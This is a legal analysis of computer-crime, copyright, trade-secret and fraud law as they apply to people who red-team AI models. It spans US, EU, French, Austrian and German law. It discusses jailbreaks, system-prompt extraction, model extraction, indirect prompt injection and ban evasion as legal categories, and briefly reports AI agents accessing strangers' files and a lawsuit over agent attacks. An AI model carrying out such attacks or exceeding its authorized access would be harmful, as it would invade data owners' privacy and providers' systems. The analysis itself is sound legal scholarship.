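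Testers still have some arguments. *Power Ventures* predates *Van Buren*, the fictitious profiles in *Sandvig* did not break the CFAA, and a sign-up page that lets anyone with an email address open an account does little to restrict access. An automated notice that one account has broken a rule is also less clear than a lawyer's letter telling a named person to stay away. The *Power Ventures* court made a similar point about blocked IP addresses, observing that a blocked person might not notice the block or might think that someone else had caused it. But a researcher who returns after an unambiguous personal ban would be taking a serious legal risk, at least in the states where *Power Ventures* is binding.

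### Who is responsible for what an agent does

AI agents make it harder to determine who accessed a computer. The most important ruling so far is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose optional assistant can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Amazon sued in November 2025 after Perplexity refused to make the browser identify the assistant in a way that would let Amazon block it.

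A trial court banned Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon in March 2026. The appeals court soon put that order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on August 4.

The decision depended heavily on how the product works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that this word refers to a person. On that reading, the assistant is a tool, and the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the court had assumed without much analysis that Power itself accessed Facebook.

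The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists issues the court did not resolve, including whether the access was authorized. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that more autonomous agents could still create liability for their developers. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only a preliminary order, so the lawsuit returned to the trial court.

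The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute wanted this result, arguing in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that a broad reading of the CFAA would discourage research. But the court's reasoning could also hurt researchers who send agents to probe other people's systems. If the user is the one who accesses a website, these researchers can't easily blame the agent or its developer. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Goldman asked what the decision means for Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could sue them.

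A tester might argue in defense that the agent acted unexpectedly. Courts have interpreted "intentionally" in the CFAA to mean that the access was the person's conscious objective. When Congress chose the word in 1986, a Senate committee explained that the word was meant to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. Suppose a tester tells an agent to examine the tester's own account, and the agent finds a stray password and uses it to open a stranger's files. The tester has probably not committed the access offense, even if giving the agent so much freedom was careless.

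The defense weakens as the tester learns more. Someone who watches the agent enter the files and lets it continue, or reads the logs and runs the same test again, can no longer claim the access was unexpected. An instruction to get in by any available means would also be strong evidence of intent. Good motives don't help, because a tester who wants to fix the flaw can still intend to enter.

AI companies may face the same question of whether they intended access that they never specifically requested. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question. A court's ruling on a developer's intent would also matter to testers. A developer's knowledge that its agents sometimes break into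 systems might be enough to show recklessness, but the access offense requires intent.

Scholars also debate how much a defendant must know. Sacharoff argues in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime* that courts have focused too much on the meaning of authorization and should use the mental element to limit the offense. On a strong version of this view, prosecutors would have to prove that testers knew they lacked permission, which would help anyone who honestly believed that an ordinary account allowed the test.

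### Other people's data and the provider's servers

Act E is closer to classic hacking than acts A to C because a real access control usually protects another person's data. That data is off limits to the tester under almost any reading of *Van Buren*.

The tester's best argument is that someone else accessed the computer. Albert and colleagues point out that in an indirect prompt injection, the agent belongs to an innocent user who unknowingly triggers the attack. That user may be the one who accesses the computer, but does so unintentionally. They think this makes liability less likely. *Amazon v. Perplexity* seems to support the argument, since it treats the agent as its user's tool.

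Relying on this would be unwise because, taken literally, it would also protect a criminal who stole the contents of thousands of mailboxes through their owners' agents, and courts would look for a way to avoid that result. A separate federal law punishes anyone who willfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A prosecutor could use that law to argue that the tester caused the victim's agent to fetch data the tester had no right to fetch.

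Act F is the easiest case because a tester who enters the provider's servers with a stolen key or by exploiting a software bug has bypassed an access restriction. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that exploiting bugs in the software beneath a model likely violates the law under both the narrow and broad readings. The main defense is permission, which a bug bounty can provide only for tests within its scope, as the dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral illustrates.

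### Damage, penalties and the $5,000 threshold

The CFAA's damage offense can apply to someone with a valid account, because it requires unauthorized damage, not unauthorized access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts have generally held that disclosing confidential information does not count as damage. Acts A and B therefore usually fall outside this offense, as long as the model works normally afterwards.

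The 2020 and 2024 papers differ a little on what counts as damage. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that making a model perform a task its creator never intended would impair its integrity. Their example was an image classifier that researchers repurposed to count squares. On that view, some jailbreaks might count as damage. In 2024, Albert and colleagues put more weight on whether the effect lasts or reaches other users. This seems more sensible, because one strange conversation doesn't change the system, though a prompt injection that corrupts an agent's memory would.

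Heavy traffic can also cause damage. In *Pulte Homes*, a federal appeals court allowed a company to sue over a union campaign that overwhelmed its phone and email systems. A tester who deliberately slowed the service for other customers could face the same kind of claim. Ordinary querying within the account's limits should not lead to one.

Some companies have tried to apply the damage offense to publication. In 2008, Boston's transit authority sued to stop three students from giving a conference talk about weaknesses in its fare system, arguing that the talk would transmit information that could damage its computers. The judge indicated that this reading was probably wrong, but the case settled without a full opinion. Albert and colleagues think that applying the damage offense to prompts in plain English could also violate the First Amendment, although they acknowledge that a court might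 treat a prompt as functional, like computer code.

A first access offense normally carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage, for private financial gain, or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if they obtained information worth more than $5,000. Stolen model weights could easily meet the last condition. Intentional damage can carry up to ten years if it causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year, or certain other serious harms.

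A company can also sue for compensation and an injunction, normally within two years. It must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and revenue lost because of an interruption. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court tied loss to technological harms, such as corrupted files, so bad publicity from a critical paper should not count.

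The $5,000 loss threshold is easier to meet than it looks. In *Power Ventures*, the time Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding was enough. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Shooting the Messenger*, warns that a company may be able to count the cost of fixing a flaw that a researcher reported. At an AI company's salaries, a few engineers' time could reach $5,000 in a day or two. A researcher who reports a flaw responsibly might therefore help create the loss the company sues over. But the company would still have to prove unauthorized access or damage, however much it spent.

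### State computer crime laws

A tester who is not liable under the CFAA may still have broken a state law. California's is especially relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. It is the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code (Schwarz, *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*).

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that California law defines access more broadly than federal law does. The California definition includes instructing a computer and causing output from it, which fairly describes prompting a model. One offense is knowingly accessing a computer and then taking, copying or using data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that the access itself need not be unauthorized.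 A valid login is therefore less of a defense in California, particularly for acts B and C. A company can also sue without showing a $5,000 loss, and a court can award it attorney's fees.

Opinions differ on how much wider the California law is in practice. Albert and colleagues describe it as very similar to the CFAA, and some judges have applied it only to people who overcame a technical barrier. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the state claim for the same reasons as the federal one, because the state law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. The words "causes the access" would weaken the position of a tester in act E.

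Texas, where SpaceXSI sends its disputes, may be riskier. Its main computer crime statute prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without the owner's effective consent, and consent is not effective if a person uses it for a purpose other than the one the owner gave it for. This is close to the reading of the federal law that the Supreme Court rejected in *Van Buren*. A prosecutor could argue that xAI's successor consents to people using Grok for ordinary purposes but not to attack its safeguards, so even act A is a crime. A Texas court might interpret the statute more narrowly to avoid criminalizing every breach of a website's terms, but *Van Buren*, which interpreted only the federal act, would not require it to.

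## Copyright, trade secret and fraud law in the United States

A tester who has not entered any computer without permission may still face claims under US copyright, trade secret or fraud law. These claims can concern what the test revealed or lies the tester told to get an account.

### Digital locks on copyrighted works

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the main American anti-circumvention law, forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly to fight digital piracy, but it can also affect people who study or repair products, because software is copyrighted too.

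A violation requires both a lock that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and an act of circumvention. A lock meets the first condition if, in normal operation, it requires some information, process or treatment to be applied with the copyright owner's authority to gain access to the work. A password is the standard example. Circumvention means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the lock, without the owner's authority.

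Courts disagree about whether the circumvention must also be connected to copyright infringement. One federal appeals court required this connection in 2004, in a case about garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010, in a case about a bot that played *World of Warcraft*. A researcher in California could therefore violate section 1201 without infringing any copyright.

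A copyright owner can sue for its losses or for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. The total could be large if a court counted each prompt as a separate act. Circumvention is a crime only if it is willful and done for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

Section 1201 also bans making or supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention. The ban could affect researchers who publish code so that others can check their results. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs.

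Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. These exemptions allow people to circumvent locks but do not allow anyone to supply the tools to do so. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on the exemptions, warned in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) that most beneficiaries need outside help, and that without it an exemption risks being worthless in practice.

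An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but only into security flaws, and the researcher must either have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. Someone who tests a hosted model against the provider's wishes meets neither condition.

### The petition for AI research

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too. A group of academics, including several of the researchers behind the 2024 safe harbor proposal, joined them. They argued that account requirements, rate limits and model safeguards might count as access controls under section 1201, and that the resulting legal risk discouraged research.

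Opponents of the proposal included film and music interests, an app industry group and the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They called it too broad and argued that the terms of service were the real obstacle. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of the research.

NTIA supported an exemption without the usual requirement of lawful acquisition or permission. It also doubted that most of the techniques violated section 1201, and it wanted the Register to say so explicitly if she agreed, because the uncertainty itself burdened researchers.

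The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption in October 2024. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but concluded that the obstacles came from the platforms' control over their own systems. A provider can close a researcher's account whether or not section 1201 applies, so an exemption would not restore access.

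She also found the evidence of harm too thin. The artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned had opened two more accounts and completed the project. Another group had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiments, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts, but it did not say that section 1201 or legal risk in general had deterred it from getting around the suspensions.

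This standard is hard to meet because researchers who abandon an idea for legal reasons rarely publish anything about it. NTIA was more willing than the Register to believe the academics' general statements about a chilling effect. The Register was also cautious because exempting conduct that was already legal could imply that similar conduct without an exemption was illegal.

### Which tests fall outside section 1201

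The refusal was less damaging to testers because the Register examined their techniques and found that section 1201 probably did not apply to most of them.

| Technique | The Register's view | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Not circumvention if the login is valid | Most trial courts that have considered valid logins agree, but not all |
| Slowing requests to stay within a rate limit | Closer to compliance than circumvention | Very little |
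| Changing internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably not circumvention | She had little evidence and cited one court decision |
| Jailbreaking a model with carefully worded prompts | Probably not circumvention | No court ruling cited |
| Jailbreaking with automatically generated text | The most similar to traditional circumvention, but perhaps still outside the law | Considerable |
| Weakening safeguards by further training | A claim would face several difficulties | Some |
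| Extracting hidden instructions | Probably not circumvention | NTIA disagreed |
| Hacking the login system | Could violate section 1201 | Depends on the method |

She reasoned that safeguards do not require users to apply any special information to reach the system or its outputs, since a nearly infinite variety of ordinary prompts will get an answer. The system also seems to process a jailbreak prompt like any other, so even if a safeguard counted as an access control, the tester might not have bypassed it in the legal sense. This makes a section 1201 claim over an ordinary jailbreak (act A) look weak.

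Hidden instructions (act B) are a harder case. NTIA argued that training a model not to reveal its system prompt puts a lock on that text, which a jailbreak circumvents. The provider also has a stronger copyright claim to a system prompt than to an ordinary answer, because people usually write system prompts, while a model's answer may have no human author. But the statute describes locks that open with the owner's authority, and a chatbot that is supposed to refuse everyone does not fit that description well. The Register's view therefore seems more persuasive, though a court could reasonably disagree.

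Her findings do not bind judges. She based them on the evidence in one rulemaking, and since a Supreme Court decision in June 2024, federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. She considered only hosted systems. Decrypting a model stored inside a phone app is much closer to what Congress had in mind. The security research exemption might protect a researcher who does this, if the researcher lawfully acquired the phone and is looking for a security flaw.

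Recovering a model's hidden reasoning from encrypted data might also count as decryption under section 1201. But that section protects only copyrighted works, and the model's reasoning may not qualify.

For act F, exploiting a software bug to get past a login could be circumvention, while using a stolen key might not be, because most of the courts the Register cited do not treat entering valid credentials as circumvention, even when the person has no permission to use them. Someone who used a stolen key would still be subject to the hacking laws, so this is not much of a defense.

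The same distinctions affect published tools. Code for producing jailbreaks is not a circumvention tool if a jailbreak is not circumvention. But if a court adopted NTIA's view of system prompts, distributing a program designed to extract them could violate the ban on circumvention tools, and the Librarian would have no power to exempt it.

In the round now under way, a notice of October 28, 2026 grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opposition comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, 2027. The deadline for new petitions passed in August 2026, so this round could produce an exemption for AI research only through one of those ten classes. The Register intends to recommend keeping every existing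 exemption except the one for medical device repair, which has to go through the full process again.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

A provider that objects to losing confidential information may have a stronger claim under trade secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner can sue someone who acquires the secret knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Disclosing or using it can also create liability.

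"Improper means" includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. The act expressly excludes reverse engineering, working backward from a product to discover how it was made. A company that buys a rival's machine and takes it apart can therefore use what it learns, unless another restriction, such as a patent, prevents it.

AI testers could argue that studying a model's answers is reverse engineering too, but the terms they agreed to usually forbid it. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed a trade secret claim against a company that had allegedly reverse engineered software in breach of its license, ruling that the breach did not make the reverse engineering improper. Texas law may be less favorable to testers, since the state's trade secret statute treats reverse engineering as proper "unless prohibited". This could matter to people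 who test Grok, because SpaceXSI sends its disputes to Texas.

Under federal trade secret law, lying is riskier than breaking a provider's ban on reverse engineering, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. A provider has a much better argument against a tester who extracts a secret through an account opened under a false name than against one who uses their own account.

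### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence's lawsuit over the system prompt of its tool for doctors raised these questions for act B. In February 2025 the company sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Mullie registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida and then sent dozens of prompts intended to reveal the system prompt, some of them disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence called the system prompt one of its "crown jewels". It said that only a handful of employees could see the prompt and that it had trained the model not to disclose it. OpenEvidence also alleged hacking, circumvention under section 1201, breach of contract and unfair competition.

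In its complaint, OpenEvidence accepted that companies commonly test competitors' products to measure performance, and compared this to tasting a rival's soda. It said Mullie was trying to get the recipe. Under that distinction, a researcher who documents dangerous answers would be in a better position than one who extracts the instructions behind them.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described the incident as a single 15-minute chat that yielded nothing confidential, in which the chatbot mostly replied that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway said Mullie had used his real name and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number. It also accused OpenEvidence's staff of using false professional details to try Pathway's product.

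Pathway mainly argued that OpenEvidence had not said what was secret about its system prompt and had alleged only attempts to obtain it. The trade secret part of Pathway's brief did not depend on a defense of lawful reverse engineering, although JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* described its position that way. An unsuccessful attempt seems a poor basis for damages under the federal act. But courts can issue injunctions against threatened misappropriation, and the separate criminal law on trade secret theft covers attempts.

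The case ended without an answer when OpenEvidence withdrew it in October 2025, after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). The withdrawal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could bring the claims again, and it planned to pursue them in the Doximity case. A third suit, against Veracity Health, was heading for settlement by the end of that month (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The Doximity case lasted another year before the two companies settled (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

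Troutman (2025), discussing the Doximity suit, raised the unresolved question of whether a system prompt can be a trade secret if anyone can extract it by asking the model in the right way. A company can protect a secret without making it impossible to steal, so one successful extraction should not be enough to defeat a claim. But if many users can easily extract the text, it may be readily ascertainable. Companies also differ in how secret they keep their prompts. Pathway pointed out that Anthropic publishes system prompts of its own.

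Publishing a system prompt in full is riskier for a researcher than privately telling the provider that it has leaked, because publication can destroy the secret and any value it had. Federal law gives individuals immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity covers the disclosure, but not necessarily how the researcher obtained the text.

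### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction (act C), the tester usually does not see the model's weights, which are the provider's most valuable secrets. The model's answers are not secret from the customer who receives them. To win a trade secret claim, a provider would have to show that the tester had worked out confidential technical details, or that a large collection of answers amounted to a secret even though no single answer did.

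The second argument has some support from *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants used a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough of the underlying database this way could be misappropriation, even though anyone could get individual quotes from the site. It returned the case to the trial court, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of liability.

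A court might distinguish a chatbot from an insurance database because the chatbot composes its answers, while the database already contains the quotes. The comparison is also more damaging to a company building a rival product than to a researcher who sends enough queries to estimate a model's size. But the researcher might still learn something the provider has deliberately kept confidential, so an academic purpose does not by itself defeat a trade secret claim.

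Criminal liability is less likely for academic work. A person commits the main federal offense of trade secret theft only if they intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intend or know that the offense will injure the owner. Individuals face up to ten years in prison.

### False names and wire fraud

Returning under a false name after a ban (act D) could be wire fraud, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison in ordinary cases. A person commits wire fraud by using interstate electronic communications, with intent to defraud, for a scheme to obtain money or property by materially false statements, even if the scheme fails. A false name is a false statement, and it is probably material if the provider would have refused the account had it known the truth. It is harder to say whether the tester obtained property and intended to defraud anyone.

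Two recent Supreme Court decisions have opposite implications for testers. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court held that depriving someone of information needed to make an economic decision is not enough for wire fraud, because such information is not traditional property. This helps a tester, since a provider's wish to choose its customers is probably not property either. But in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor that won painting work by lying about its use of a disadvantaged supplier. The Court held that fraud does not require intent to cause the customer a net financial loss.

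After *Kousisis*, a tester cannot rely on having paid full price for the second account. A prosecutor could say that the lie persuaded the provider to supply valuable computing services it would otherwise have withheld. The tester could reply that the contractor in *Kousisis* was after money, while a paying subscriber pays for the use of a chatbot. It is unclear whether such access counts as property. The tester's reply is weaker if they created many accounts to collect free credits, and weaker still if they wanted trade secrets, because the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property since 1987.

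Lack of intent may be a better defense. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that wire fraud requires an intent to deceive *and* cheat, meaning to deprive the victim of money or property through the deception. Someone who pays for an account, looks for flaws and reports them to the provider can plausibly deny intending to cheat it. But losing that argument would have severe consequences, and the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research covers charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, not wire fraud.

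Prosecutors have charged people with wire fraud for evading limits on online accounts. In 2010 they charged the operators of Wiseguy Tickets, who had used bots and false identities to buy large numbers of event tickets at the normal price and resell them. A federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the charges, and the main defendants later pleaded guilty. The case shows how broadly the statute can apply, but it is a weaker guide to what a researcher should expect, because Wiseguy made millions of dollars from the scheme.

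A company can also sue for fraud under state law, but it generally has to show that it lost something by relying on a false statement. In the 1990s, reporters for the television network ABC lied on job applications to investigate food handling at Food Lion supermarkets. A jury awarded the company over $5.5 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. In 1999 an appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because Food Lion had not shown that the lies caused the losses it claimed. The company was left with $2 in damages on other claims. An AI provider that received its usual subscription fee might also have trouble showing that a researcher's lie caused it a loss.

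### The 2026 bill on model extraction

Congress has been considering sanctions for model extraction. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 in April 2026, after American companies complained that Chinese competitors were training models on their outputs, a practice known as distillation. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* relayed a report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were possible targets.

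As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also involve at least one of the following:

- getting around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
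- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
- breaking terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to build or improve another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries or the coordinated use of several accounts.

Under the bill, the State Department would publish the names of foreign attackers. The Commerce Department and other agencies would decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations, and the president could freeze their American assets. The bill does not create a new offense for Americans who extract models, but an American who did business with a sanctioned researcher could face criminal penalties.

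The targets include people and organizations based in or controlled from China or Russia, as well as any foreign person who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model. A researcher in Zurich or Berlin could therefore qualify as a target.

Supporters see the bill as a way to protect export controls on AI chips. FDD Action, an advocacy group that takes a hard line on China, argues in *Endorsements* (2026) that Chinese companies evade those controls by distilling American models instead of training their own. Supporters can also point out that the bill calls authorized model training a legitimate research method and excludes work that complies with a provider's terms or has the provider's permission.

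That exclusion gives little protection to independent researchers, because their work often breaks the terms. Measuring a model's properties or documenting dangerous answers would normally fall outside the definition, since the researcher is not building another model. But researchers do train models on other models' outputs. In 2023, a Stanford group built a small model called Alpaca using 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The bill could target a Swiss team that did this in breach of the provider's terms, but not an American one. A foreign safety researcher who trained a program to detect dangerous answers could have the same problem, particularly with Claude, because Anthropic's ban on training is not limited to competing models.

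The government would probably focus on large commercial operations, and sanctions would be discretionary. Even so, a European university's lawyers might hesitate to approve a project that depended on American officials showing restraint. A clear exception for noncommercial research would reduce that concern, although companies might try to disguise commercial distillation as academic work.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 on April 22, 2026, one week after the bill was introduced. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated in May that implementing the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. At the end of June it was still a House bill, and FDD Action was urging Congress to pass it.

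## Unauthorized access under EU and German law

EU law leaves hacking offenses to national criminal codes, but *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets a minimum that those codes must meet in every member state except Denmark. Article 3 requires states to punish people who intentionally access all or part of an information system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The maximum penalty must be at least two years in prison.

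Access is without right if the owner or another right holder has not authorized it, or if national law does not permit it. A user who breaks a provider's terms could meet this definition, but Article 3 of the directive requires states to punish that user only if they also infringe a security measure. The American access offense has no such explicit requirement. The directive does not define a security measure, so it is unclear whether a model's refusals or filters count as one.

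States may leave minor cases unpunished, for instance where the damage and the risk to other people's interests are insignificant. A jailbreak that a researcher keeps within their own account and reports to the provider could well count as minor.

States must have jurisdiction over people who commit an offense while on their territory, even if the computer they target is abroad. A researcher in Paris or Berlin who attacks a provider's server in Virginia can therefore face prosecution at home as well as in the United States.

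Article 7 covers passwords, access codes and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing hacking offenses. States must punish people who make, sell or distribute these tools without right, but only if they intend someone to use them for such an offense. According to Recital 16, the intent requirement protects people who produce tools for legitimate purposes, such as testing security. A researcher who publishes code so that others can repeat a test therefore has a good defense, even if criminals could use the code too.

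### What recital 17 can and cannot do

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Under recital 17, breaking access limits in a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that would be the "sole basis for criminal proceedings". The recital also excludes criminal liability for people who do not know their access is unauthorized and for people a company has assigned to test its security.

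Courts can use a recital to interpret an article whose meaning is unclear, but a recital is not binding. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's provisions. National courts must interpret their own law in line with a directive as far as possible, so a defendant could cite recital 17 where a national offense is ambiguous. But the directive only sets a minimum, and the recital does not stop a state from punishing more than the directive requires.

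The word "sole" also limits the usefulness of Recital 17, because a prosecutor could argue that someone who got past a filter, or used a false name after a ban, did more than break the terms. The recital fits model extraction (act C) better, because the tester has often breached only the contract.

### France and Austria

Many states went beyond the directive's minimum. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017) found that nine of today's member states, including France, Belgium and Portugal, did not require the offender to get around a security measure. Other states' laws were narrower than the directive. Latvia required substantial harm, while Austria and Luxembourg required a special intention.

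| | Directive | France | Austria | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security measure | Required | Not required | A specific measure in the system | Special protection of the data |
| Further intent | None | None | To learn protected personal data, or to disadvantage someone | None |
| Victim's role | Left to the states | No complaint needed | Must authorize the prosecution | Complaint needed, unless there is a special public interest |
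| Maximum prison term for the basic offense | At least two years | Three years | Two years | Three years |

Article 323-1 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who "fraudulently" accesses or remains in all or part of a data processing system. The current version, in force since January 2023 and quoted in Bourlier's *Intrusion frauduleuse dans un Système de Traitement Automatisé de Données*, allows a fine of €100,000. According to a French university handout, *Intrusions frauduleuses dans un système de traitement automatisé de données STAD*, "fraudulently" means that the person knew they were not allowed to enter or stay. The person does not need to have lied or wanted to make money.

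French courts have ruled both ways where the owner left a system open. In the *Tati* case of 2002, a Paris appeals court acquitted a man who had used an ordinary browser to reach unprotected data on a company's website. But in 2015 France's highest court upheld the conviction of a blogger who had found documents from the health agency ANSES through Google and downloaded them. According to the judgment reproduced by Lexing (2015), the defense argued that nobody can fraudulently remain in an unprotected system. The lower court had cleared the blogger of unlawful entry, but found that he stayed after realizing the site was supposed to require a login.

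French law is therefore risky for a tester who returns after a ban (act D), because the ban shows that the tester knew they were unwelcome, and the prosecutor does not have to identify a security measure. A jailbreaker with a valid account (act A) can at least argue that they were always allowed to use the chat. Extracting hidden instructions (act B) carries a further risk, because Article 323-3 makes fraudulently extracting data from a system a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison.

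French law is more lenient about hacking tools. The offense applies only to people who lack a legitimate reason, and the law lists research and computer security as examples of legitimate reasons, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale.

Austria's offense is much narrower. Section 118a of its Criminal Code, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 118a StGB Widerrechtlicher Zugriff auf ein Computersystem*, requires the offender to overcome a specific security measure. The offender must also aim either to learn personal data that someone has a legitimate interest in keeping secret, or to put someone at a disadvantage by using the system or data in it that were not meant for the offender.

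A tester who only wants to show the provider that its safeguards fail would normally have neither aim. Someone who sets out to read a stranger's messages (act E) has the first, even if they plan to report the flaw afterwards. A provider might argue that a researcher who published its hidden instructions meant to hurt it, but it is doubtful that embarrassing a company counts as a disadvantage when the researcher's purpose is to get a flaw fixed.

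Austrian prosecutors also need the victim's authorization to prosecute under section 118a, so a case could not go ahead if the only victim was a provider that refused to give it. This makes a provider's promise not to pursue researchers more valuable in Austria than in France. Even so, Netzpolitischer Abend AT's *77. Netzpolitischer Abend am 22.10.2026* (2026), an October announcement for a discussion in the Austrian parliament, warned that people who find and responsibly report flaws still risk criminal proceedings. Austria's National Council had asked the government in January to look into better legal protection.

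### Germany's section 202a, word by word

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who overcomes special protection against unauthorized access and so gains access, without authorization, to data not meant for them. The data must be stored or transmitted electronically or in another form that people cannot directly perceive.

*Access* has a broad meaning. Until 2007 the offender had to obtain the data, but since then gaining access has been enough. Germany's justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) explains in its 2024 reform proposal, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches*, that a person has access once they can view the data, even if they do not copy or read them.

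Whether data are *not meant for* someone depends on the wishes of the person entitled to control the data, usually whoever stored them. Using data for a forbidden purpose does not in itself make the access unauthorized, so a clerk who may open a customer file does not violate section 202a by opening it out of curiosity. The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Van Buren*. This rule helps testers whose only fault is how they used an ordinary account.

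Weak protection can still count as *special protection*. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the German Informatics Society, says the usual test is whether getting past the barrier generally takes more than an insignificant amount of time and technical effort. But it cites a 2020 decision of the Federal Court of Justice under which the existence of protection matters more than how hard it is to overcome. A regional court in Aachen even accepted a password that the software company Modern Solution had left unencrypted in its program.

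Section 202a does, however, require a technical barrier. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice held that copying unencrypted data from the magnetic strips of payment cards did not violate the section, because nothing specially protected the data from being read. A notice or contract that forbids access is not enough, because it gives the offender nothing technical to overcome.

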